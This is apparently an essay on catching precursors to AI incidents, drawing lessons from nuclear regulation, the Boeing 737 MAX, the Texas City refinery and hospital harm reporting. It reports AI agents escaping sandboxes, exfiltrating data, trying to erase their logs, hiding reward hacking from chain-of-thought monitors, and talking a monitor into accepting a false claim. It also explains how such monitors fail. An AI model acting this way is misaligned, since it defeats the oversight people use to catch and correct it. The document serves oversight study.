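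The July intrusion began in evaluations, which seem to fall under the working-hours rule. That rule might have been good enough in July. Responders would have seen an alert from Thursday 9 July by Friday morning in California, before the agents extracted the first data from Hugging Face at about 9:40 that evening. But an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the warning time that OpenAI reported.

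Automatic pauses would reduce this risk. Some critical alerts can already stop the affected work while the investigation continues, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For evaluations that run overnight, that safeguard may matter more than any further improvement in detection.

### The September escape

OpenAI's detection of the network escape in September is better evidence because the monitors were running live and nobody knew the outcome in advance. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later.

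Eighteen minutes is fast for people, but agents can do a lot in that time. During the first three hours of the July message board, agents posted an average of 6.6 messages a minute, which would be about 120 messages in 18 minutes. The monitor also caught the escape only after it had happened, and nobody had found the faulty network setting beforehand.

OpenAI responded more cautiously than in July. It paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, whereas it had restarted its hacking evaluations two days after taking the compromised package service offline. The speed of the September alert probably mattered less than OpenAI's willingness to stop and look for the cause.

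One detection is a very small sample, and a monitor that catches only 5% of such escapes could still have caught this one. The case also comes from advanced training, where alerts can reach someone at any hour, so it provides little evidence about slower-moving alerts from other workloads.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Monitors rely heavily on a model's reasoning because its actions alone are much harder to interpret. *Monitoring Monitorability* tests how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour under different conditions and finds that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer, and that most of the advanced models it covers were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

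*Monitoring Monitorability* warns that changes in training methods, data, or even scale alone could make a model's written reasoning less useful to overseers. OpenAI says some advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. This makes an innocent-looking transcript weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though it doesn't mean the models are hiding anything.

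Using the monitors to correct a model can teach it to hide misconduct. After training penalised agents for revealing misconduct in their reasoning, OpenAI saw them keep exploiting faulty rewards without mentioning it. Now, when a monitor flags a training sample, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, so the model has no incentive to hide what it does.

This protects the monitor, but a model that earns a high reward by cheating still learns that cheating works. Someone has to act on the alert by repairing the task or stopping the run. An oversight group needs to see how many flagged tasks staff have repaired, because a model can learn bad habits even in a training run with excellent monitoring.

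Network logs and system records are a useful check because they don't depend on what a model writes. Layer 3 compares them with the transcript. This might have helped with Anthropic's Mythos 5, where a monitor accepted the model's argument that the internet it saw was a simulation. However, logs have to be out of the agents' reach. Some of the July agents tried to erase or alter their own records, although OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw.

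### When AI has to read the records

People can't read most of this material. The July agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. OpenAI's later review covered millions of transcripts. Oversight groups therefore increasingly depend on AI models to select the records people should see.

OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other models in the same series, Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. A company that switched to a cheaper monitor could catch a much smaller share of cases, and an oversight group that saw only the alerts might mistake the drop in alerts for better behaviour.

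Chan described the AI tools that investigators used on the July records as "super, super unreliable". Those investigators had months to question the results. A responder with 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false has much less chance to notice that an AI summary is wrong.

An oversight group can check these tools without reading everything. For example, two people could each read the same random sample of 700 July messages in about six hours and compare their judgements with the AI's. If the AI had missed 5% of the messages that both people considered serious, the group would have some reason to trust its summaries, but if it had missed half, a week with few alerts would be little evidence that there had been few serious messages.

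## How well have nuclear plants and their regulators caught precursors?

The American nuclear industry has had a regular published count of precursors since soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. No AI company publishes a regular count of the precursors it finds. Several layers of reviewers, inside and outside the operating companies, also watch each reactor. The industry's record gives some idea of how much an organised search for precursors can achieve, but in one case every layer of reviewers missed a hole growing in the top of a reactor until it had almost gone through.

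### Four layers of review

The first layer at an American plant is its *corrective action programme*. Workers report faults, such as a leaking valve, and managers decide how urgent each one is, look for its cause and assign the repair. A plant can generate thousands of reports in a year, so a serious one may be among many trivial ones.

The next group is a safety review board of senior staff and often a few outsiders, which looks at serious events and proposed changes to the plant. It resembles the second line in the three lines model.

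Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other plants, to watch people work and compare what they do with the industry's best practice.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. It keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and its regional offices supervise the inspectors and send specialists.

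### From an event to a probability

In 1978 a committee reviewing the government's first large study of reactor risk recommended applying the study's methods to real events that could have led to an accident. The NRC founded the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme looks for events that brought a plant closer to *core damage*, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and starts to fail.

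The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process, which has five main steps:

1. The plant's owner reports the event. Federal rules require a report for certain kinds of event, including many failures of safety systems.
2. A national laboratory compares the report with a fixed list of criteria. This removes about 85% of reports.
3. An NRC analyst looks at the rest. Sometimes a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that the event was not a precursor. The analyst also checks whether anything else at the plant was out of order at the time.
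4. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened, and calculates the probability of core damage.
5. A second analyst checks the work. If the event is a precursor, the owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the result.

The model lists the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure. If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, for example, the analyst treats that loss as certain and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If a safety system was broken but was never needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the fault added to the risk of core damage while it lasted.

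Suppose, with made-up figures, that a plant normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, and that a broken emergency generator raises this to 5 in 100,000. If the generator is broken for 94 days, or about a quarter of a year, the added probability is roughly 1 in 100,000. Because the added probability grows with the time the generator stays broken, finding the fault in nine days would have cut it by about 90%.

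A fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls a precursor "important" if it adds at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it adds at least one in 1,000. The NRC uses significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

On 24 July 2024, one of the two reactors at the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. No harm followed, but a plant in this state depends on equipment normally kept in reserve. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a calculated 4 in a million chance of core damage given the loss of power, which made the event a minor precursor.

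A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that March came out slightly higher, at 6 in a million, but did not count as a precursor. The NRC raises the threshold at some plants for events that shut a reactor down, to keep fairly ordinary shutdowns off the list, and Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on where the NRC sets the threshold.

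The search for overlapping faults may be the part of the process most worth copying. The NRC gives the example of an emergency generator that fails its monthly test. Analysts assume it could have been out of order since it last passed, then look for other equipment that was unavailable in the same month. If the plant's other generator was down for five days of maintenance, the plant may have had no working generator for those five days, but no one could tell this from either record alone. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when different people knew about the agents' message board and about the compromised server.

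### What the count shows

Plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. NRC inspectors' findings at Waterford revealed a tenth precursor, for which the plant's owner had not submitted an event report.

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. An earlier NRC annual report, apparently the one for 2018, gave 138 for the decade before it. The number of operating reactors fell by only about a tenth between the two periods, so closures explain little of the drop. The overall rate shows no statistically significant trend within the latest decade.

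The NRC takes this as evidence that plants are managing risk well and that its oversight works. That is plausible, but a moderate deterioration could easily go unnoticed in the data. At about seven precursors a year, chance alone will often move the count by two or three. Precursors from emergency generator failures are already increasing, with 16 in the last three years, matching the programme's highest three-year total. Two events also account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to the level of danger.

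The programme finds cases that ordinary enforcement leaves out. NRC inspectors rate the seriousness of a problem only if the plant's owner did something wrong, but a storm or an unlucky equipment failure can bring a reactor just as close to an accident. About half of the precursors in the latest decade came from inspectors' findings, and the rest from the programme's own analyses. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to keep this work independent of the people who license reactors.

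The count is less useful for estimating what share of all precursors were caught, because the programme can assess only faults that someone has found. Plants do not usually have to report the failure of a single backup when others still work, and analysts look back no further than a year for overlapping faults.

The NRC was still running the programme in 2026 and published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* that June. However, it is cutting back the inspections that supply much of the programme's evidence. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, with earlier savings, cut routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). For a typical reactor, that means a drop from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245 (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). The NRC will also check plants'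 corrective action programmes with teams of two instead of four, once every three years (slides by Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*).

The NRC's reason for reducing inspections is that plants have become safer since 2000 and some inspections rarely found anything. This is a sensible use of limited staff if those inspections found little because there was little to find. But fewer inspections will probably mean fewer findings, even if the plants get no safer. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners also changed the criteria for deciding which findings are more than minor. Before treating a lower precursor count in 2027 as an improvement, readers would need to check how much of it comes from reports that owners must file regardless of inspections.

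### Davis-Besse: the warnings

Davis-Besse is a reactor in Ohio that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary ran in 2002. The water that cools its core is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in its lid, or *head*. The head is a dome of carbon steel more than six and a half inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. If a nozzle cracks, water can escape, turn to steam and leave boric acid on top of the head. Wet boric acid can eat through carbon steel quickly.

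Engineers had known about each part of this problem for years. A French reactor had a cracked nozzle in 1991, and in 1993 the American industry considered whether such a crack could cause severe corrosion of the head. It concluded that workers would see boric acid during routine inspections well before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed, but encouraged plants to develop better ways of detecting small leaks. No plant installed a system designed to do this, according to the NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

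Workers at Davis-Besse saw the boric acid. In 1996 an engineer filed a problem report about deposits on the head, and it became one of the plant's ten oldest open reports before anyone resolved it, according to the task force's working notes (NRC, 2002). A structure around the head made it hard to inspect and clean, but the plant kept postponing a modification to improve access. In 1998, boric acid corroded the fasteners on a valve elsewhere in the cooling system. By 1999, boric acid and rust were clogging filters in the reactor building, and staff responded by changing the filters more often.

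The deposits had a familiar and less worrying explanation. Joints above the head also leaked boric acid onto it, and engineers expected the acid to dry into crystals that would do little damage. As in the accidents Turner studied, the manageable problem hid a worse one. Because leaking joints accounted for the white deposits, nobody established whether the nozzles were leaking too.

The plant's internal reviewers did not correct this reading. The task force found that the company's assessments of its own safety were ineffective, that managers took too little part in important decisions and did not question what they were told, and that staff had long accepted degraded equipment. It also found weaknesses in the programme for employees to raise concerns. Several people helped clean the head without raising an issue.

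The NRC's resident inspector had a chance to catch the problem in spring 2000, when the plant was shut for refuelling, almost two years before the cavity was found. The senior inspector learned there was boric acid on the head but did not tell his supervisor or look into it. His regional office was concentrating on other plants that seemed more troubled.

INPO's visits did not lead to the discovery either. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its teams saw the deposits and accepted the plant's explanation or never learned of them.

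### Davis-Besse: the delayed shutdown

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nozzles with cracks running around them. These are more dangerous than cracks running along a nozzle, because they can make the nozzle break off and let the cooling water escape. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracks at every other reactor of Davis-Besse's design, and the dangerous kind at all but one of them.

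FirstEnergy wanted to wait for the reactor's next refuelling in spring 2002. NRC staff began drafting an order to shut it down, but after the company supplied more information, they let the reactor run for 47 more days, until 16 February. In return, the company agreed to take steps to reduce the risk and to examine every nozzle.

In 2006 FirstEnergy's subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the state of the reactor vessel head and the quality of earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Still, the NRC did not need the company's information to know that every comparable reactor had cracks.

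The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, investigated the delay and reported in December 2002 that it was largely meant to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also concluded that NRC staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the rules required reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman disputed these conclusions. This reversal of the burden of proof resembles NASA's before the Challenger accident, although the NRC was a regulator and did not sell electricity.

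A numerical risk model did not prevent the mistake. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* that the NRC's calculation understated the risk. Even the understated figure was above the level the NRC normally accepted.

### Davis-Besse: the hole

Workers examined the nozzles after the shutdown and found several cracks. While they were repairing the third nozzle, it tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. On 5 March 2002 they found that it had tipped because boric acid had eaten a 20-to-30-square-inch cavity all the way through the carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, which was not designed for this, had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch.

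Davis-Besse was a near miss. The US Energy Department's *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the cavity as found "by chance", which is true in that the workers were looking for cracks. But they were looking because the NRC had insisted that every nozzle be examined, so the regulator deserves some credit for the discovery, as well as blame for how late it came.

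The precursor programme later estimated that the damage to the head, together with other faults, had added 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage. This remains the most recent event the programme has classed as significant. The plant had come closer to core damage in 1985, when it lost its main water supply and an operator's error disabled the backup. The NRC put the chance of core damage then at 1 in 100.

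| Layer | Evidence it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | Boric acid on the head, a problem report from 1996, clogged filters | Staff treated the symptoms and put off the cause |
| Plant's managers and internal reviewers | Staff reports and years of recurring leaks | They accepted degraded equipment and asked too few questions |
| INPO | Not public | Its visits did not uncover the damage |
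| NRC resident inspector | Knowledge of deposits on the head in 2000 | He did not follow them up or tell his supervisor |
| NRC specialists and headquarters | Corrosion tests; cracks at every similar reactor | Few staff knew the test results; managers accepted a delay |

The task force concluded that the damage could have been prevented. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. It also blamed the plant for neglecting safety problems and the NRC for failing to connect information it already had. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page lists 51 recommendations, 49 of which senior managers endorsed.

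### Why four layers did not help more

Extra layers should make a miss very unlikely if the layers' misses are unrelated. If four groups each miss 30% of precursors independently, all four will miss fewer than 1%. But if all four share a false belief that makes them miss the precursor in one case in twenty, the combined miss rate rises to almost 6%, and adding a fifth group with the same belief would barely reduce it.

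From 1993, Davis-Besse and the NRC both believed that workers would notice a leak before it did serious damage. The NRC had accepted the industry's view without independently verifying several of its main assumptions. Tests had shown that boric acid solution could corrode steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, it would go through the reactor head in about 20 months. Davis-Besse ran for about 22 months between its refuelling shutdowns in 2000 and 2002, so even a careful inspection at every refuelling might have come too late. Some people at the NRC knew about these tests, but most of the staff did not.

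An independent reviewer who accepted the 1993 assumption would probably have dismissed the deposits too. It would have been more useful to have one layer of oversight test the assumption itself, for example by checking whether a small leak could go unnoticed for a full operating cycle.

The NRC has since worked on how it uses past events. In 2025 its Inspector General found that the agency used past events effectively when inspecting emergency generators, but should update its guidance and assess the programme that collects them (NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience*).

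### What gives INPO's findings force

INPO is the best-known example of an industry that inspects itself, and the standard study of it is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by public policy scholar Joseph Rees. As the title suggests, Rees argues that companies cooperate because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care how well the others ran their plants.

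INPO cannot fine a company or close its plant. It gives each plant a rating, and its president goes through the results with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those whose plants did poorly have to face their peers. The ratings also affect what plants pay for insurance. INPO's staff can take a problem to a company's chief executive, and if necessary to its board, without going through the managers they are criticising.

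In Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had repeatedly promised to improve. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's board that its management was at fault, and the top executives had left within about a year.

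INPO had recognised the problem long before the shutdown and had told people with the power to act, but they did so only after the NRC closed the plant. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends heavily on a regulator that companies fear more. This seems right, although INPO also provided a detailed criticism of the company's management by people who had run similar plants, which the NRC could not easily have done.

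It is harder to say how much INPO has improved safety. American plants ran much more reliably by the 1990s, but the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same years, and every operating company belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. INPO also keeps its findings private, which may make companies more frank, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public. As a result, outsiders cannot count the precursors that INPO's teams catch.

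Most of the electricity companies also served separate regions and hardly competed, so a visiting engineer from another plant was not a threat. AI companies do compete, and one that let a rival's staff watch its training runs would risk revealing its most valuable secrets. It might also gain customers if a rival had a minor accident, though probably not if a disaster led governments to restrict the whole industry.

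### What AI lacks

Analysts have no accepted way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from an AI precursor. Reactor analysts can make the equivalent estimate for nuclear plants because they agree on the outcome to avoid, know most of the routes to it, and have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. An AI agent can look for a new route when one is blocked. There is little data on how often a model that escapes its sandbox goes on to do serious harm, and experts disagree about what the worst outcomes would be.

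On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders received an alert and found agents moving through the company's network. One analyst might guess a 50% chance that the agents would reach outside systems, a 50% chance that nobody would stop them in time, and a 1% chance that the result would be catastrophic. Multiplying these gives a one in 400 chance of catastrophe, which would be a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. Another analyst might reasonably choose 5%, 20% and 0.01%, which gives one in a million, the lowest probability the NRC counts as a precursor. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, and nobody could settle from existing data which is closer to the truth.

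The nuclear figures are also less exact than they look. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. The calculation behind the Davis-Besse delay shows that a model can produce a precise, reassuring result for a reactor whose condition nobody has properly checked.

Much of the precursor programme works without a probability estimate. Its first screening removes most reports using a fixed list of qualitative criteria. An AI company could write a similar list that includes any unplanned internet access, any communication between agents that should be separate, and any evaluation that runs without a monitor. All three occurred in the same evaluations at OpenAI in late June 2026. An AI company could require a report each time one of these events occurred and have someone outside the team look for other such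 events in the same period.

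## What do aviation, chemical plants and hospitals show?

The American nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether new aircraft are safe to fly, relies heavily on employees of the companies that build them. On Boeing's 737 MAX, some of those employees noticed problems that later contributed to two crashes but did not tell the FAA.

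### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Federal law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf. These *authorised representatives* are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would, although the company pays and supervises them. The FAA has delegated work this way for more than 50 years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex. Regulators in other countries do the same.

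The main source on how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A programme created in 2005 let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives. Boeing's managers and advisers then stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce how many questions the engineers had to answer. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and thought this check was gone.

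During the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, or one for roughly every 60 representatives. An international review found that only six of those engineers were senior. The FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

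The FAA meant to have its own engineers review new or safety-critical features. At first it kept the review of safety documents for the software that later contributed to both crashes, but then delegated that too.

### What the representatives noticed

That software, called MCAS, automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions to offset the effect of new, larger engines on its handling. It took its readings from one of two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

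People at Boeing had come across parts of this problem years earlier:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of the test.
- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
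- In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted them.
- In August 2017, Boeing learned that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

The committee found no evidence that any representative told the FAA about these problems. The June 2016 warning came 28 months before the first crash, which was enough time to redesign the software. The representatives who raised concerns had recognised a danger, but they reported it only to colleagues who could dismiss it. Some of them may have followed the rules, because the committee acknowledges that not every failure to tell the FAA broke an FAA rule.

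Warnings also seem to have missed a key decision-maker inside Boeing. In March 2016 the company gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. The chief project engineer who approved the change later told the committee that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had caused trouble in the simulator. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

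Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had firm orders for 200, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.

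Hindsight may make these warnings look clearer than they were. The committee's staff searched an estimated 600,000 pages of records knowing which system had failed, and the representatives must have raised many other concerns that turned out not to matter. But the 2015 question and the 2016 concerns are in emails from the time, and they identify the fault, so investigators did not have to infer that somebody had recognised it.

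### Pressure inside Boeing and the FAA

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives. 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 737 MAX's program manager and chief project engineer both knew of the survey but told the committee they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The survey is useful because Boeing ran it before either crash, so hindsight can't have influenced the answers. It does not show that pressure kept any particular warning from the FAA. Boeing's procedures alone might have kept warnings from the FAA, since they limited what representatives could discuss with the agency directly.

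FAA engineers also had warnings rejected, in their case by their own managers. The warnings concerned the protection of rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Neither problem caused the MAX crashes, but both cases suggest that a regulator's experts can lose an argument with a company even when they do have the evidence.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors objected to a planned reorganisation. They wrote that checking designs after certification was unlikely to catch unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping more work at the FAA, and they were not writing about MCAS, but the MAX crashes fit their prediction.

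In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA back the power to approve individual representatives and set penalties for companies that interfere with their work. Boeing also reorganised how it managed its representatives. In 2024 an expert panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect a representative's pay.

### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

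In December 2018, about six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, the MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It had already issued a directive that told pilots how to respond to the fault but did not name MCAS.

If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years. The chance of at least one in the three months between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash would then be about 11%. The FAA's model would have given a lower figure, because far fewer aircraft were flying in early 2019 than Boeing expected to sell. Officials may therefore have thought the short-term risk was tolerable. The second crash makes it more likely that the estimate was too low, but does not prove it.

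The agency said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to stop. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. A good analysis of a precursor does little if the people with the authority to stop don't read it. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee nine months after the grounding that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

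### Reporting schemes that protect the reporter

Airline pilots have a much safer way to report precursors than Boeing's representatives had. It grew out of a 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

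The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to run the scheme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

Three rules protect the people who report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. This last rule also gives pilots a reason to report. By contrast, a Boeing representative who went to the FAA in 2016 would have gained nothing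 and risked annoying their employer.

After the Ethiopian crash, The Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints about the MAX in the scheme's database, including one from a captain who called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Two other reports described the nose dropping just after the crew switched on the autopilot. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so it probably didn't cause those events. An analyst who saw only those two reports might have investigated the MAX but looked for the wrong fault.

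Pilots could not have reported the design fault before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had not told them MCAS existed. Only people inside Boeing had enough information to recognise it. A confidential reporting scheme therefore works best for dangers that its users can recognise.

NASA's scheme also can't measure recall, because reporting is voluntary. Nobody has run a controlled test of how many accidents it prevents. The scheme is still better evidence of what protection can achieve than a company's open-door policy, because large numbers of people have used it for 50 years.

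Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous, no-fault reporting scheme for AI. Who runs it would matter, since pilots came forward only when someone other than their regulator received the reports. Hiding the source of a report would be harder than in aviation because only a few companies train the most capable models, while NASA can conceal one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

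On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant. Flammable liquid flowed into an old vent system that released it into the air instead of burning it off, and the vapour ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close by.

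The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994, two of which led to fires. Operators had also let the liquid in the tower rise too high during most of its recent restarts. Each of these earlier events involved part of the sequence that later killed people.

However, the refinery looked safe by BP's headline figures. Its injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. BP then commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which examined all five of its American refineries. The Baker Panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

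Handrails, gloves and careful lifting prevent ordinary injuries, while working gauges, sound pipes and safe vents prevent explosions. If a refinery cut its injuries from 20 a year to 10 while its annual chance of an explosion rose from 0.1% to 1%, it would still have a 95% chance of getting through the next five years without an explosion. Its managers would probably see injuries fall and no explosion to suggest that the refinery had become more dangerous.

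BP did have better information. In January 2005, consultants reported from a survey that the refinery's workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. The survey detected a real warning sign, and local managers received it about two months before the explosion. That was probably too late to replace the vent system, but moving the trailers would have taken much less time.

Like BP, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the government regulator, relied on injury rates. It targeted many of its inspections at sites with high rates, which steered inspectors away from BP's refinery, where rates were low. An outside body adds much less if it uses the same measure as the company it oversees.

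An AI company could make this mistake by reporting how often its chatbot gives harmful answers. That rate could fall every month while agents in its training runs probed the network more often, because making the chatbot's answers less harmful doesn't make the sandbox more secure.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The chemical industry had tried to police itself well before Texas City. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. From the late 1980s, the main American trade association required its members to follow the programme's codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the early years, the programme did not require outside verification, and members that fell short faced no serious penalty.

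In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox analyzed toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and industry. Members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined.

Companies chose whether to join, so this finding does not prove that membership made them worse. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, and some may have joined to improve their reputation. The finding is fairly strong evidence that signing up to a code does not reliably indicate improvement when nobody checks whether members follow it.

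In two later studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for companies' reasons for joining. They also found that members polluted more than they otherwise would have, but they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. That estimate depends on their statistical correction being right, and two-thirds is a surprisingly large effect for a voluntary code.

One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies may regulate themselves better against theft of their models than against harm to outsiders. Anthropic's break-ins at least fit this pattern, since the victims were other organisations and the company took months to notice.

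### What hospitals record

Unlike most of these cases, hospitals have an independent count of the problems there were to find. The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had clinicians review the medical records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The clinicians identified instances of harm caused by care, such as infections and bad reactions to drugs. The Inspector General then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded each one.

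*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of patient harm events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, identified 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed 49% of them.

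TechTarget describes the rise from 14% to 51% as an improvement, and some of it probably is, but the figures may overstate how much hospitals improved. The 2012 title refers only to incident reporting systems, while the 2025 study also counted cases found by other kinds of surveillance. A broader definition of "captured" would raise the rate even if staff reported no more than before.

Staff often missed a case because they did not think it counted as harm, or because recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG blames narrow definitions. In these cases staff had seen the evidence but not recognised it.

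Definitions can't explain every reporting gap. HHS OIG's list of its studies, *Adverse Events*, includes a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization. Staff seem unlikely to have thought such falls were too minor to report.

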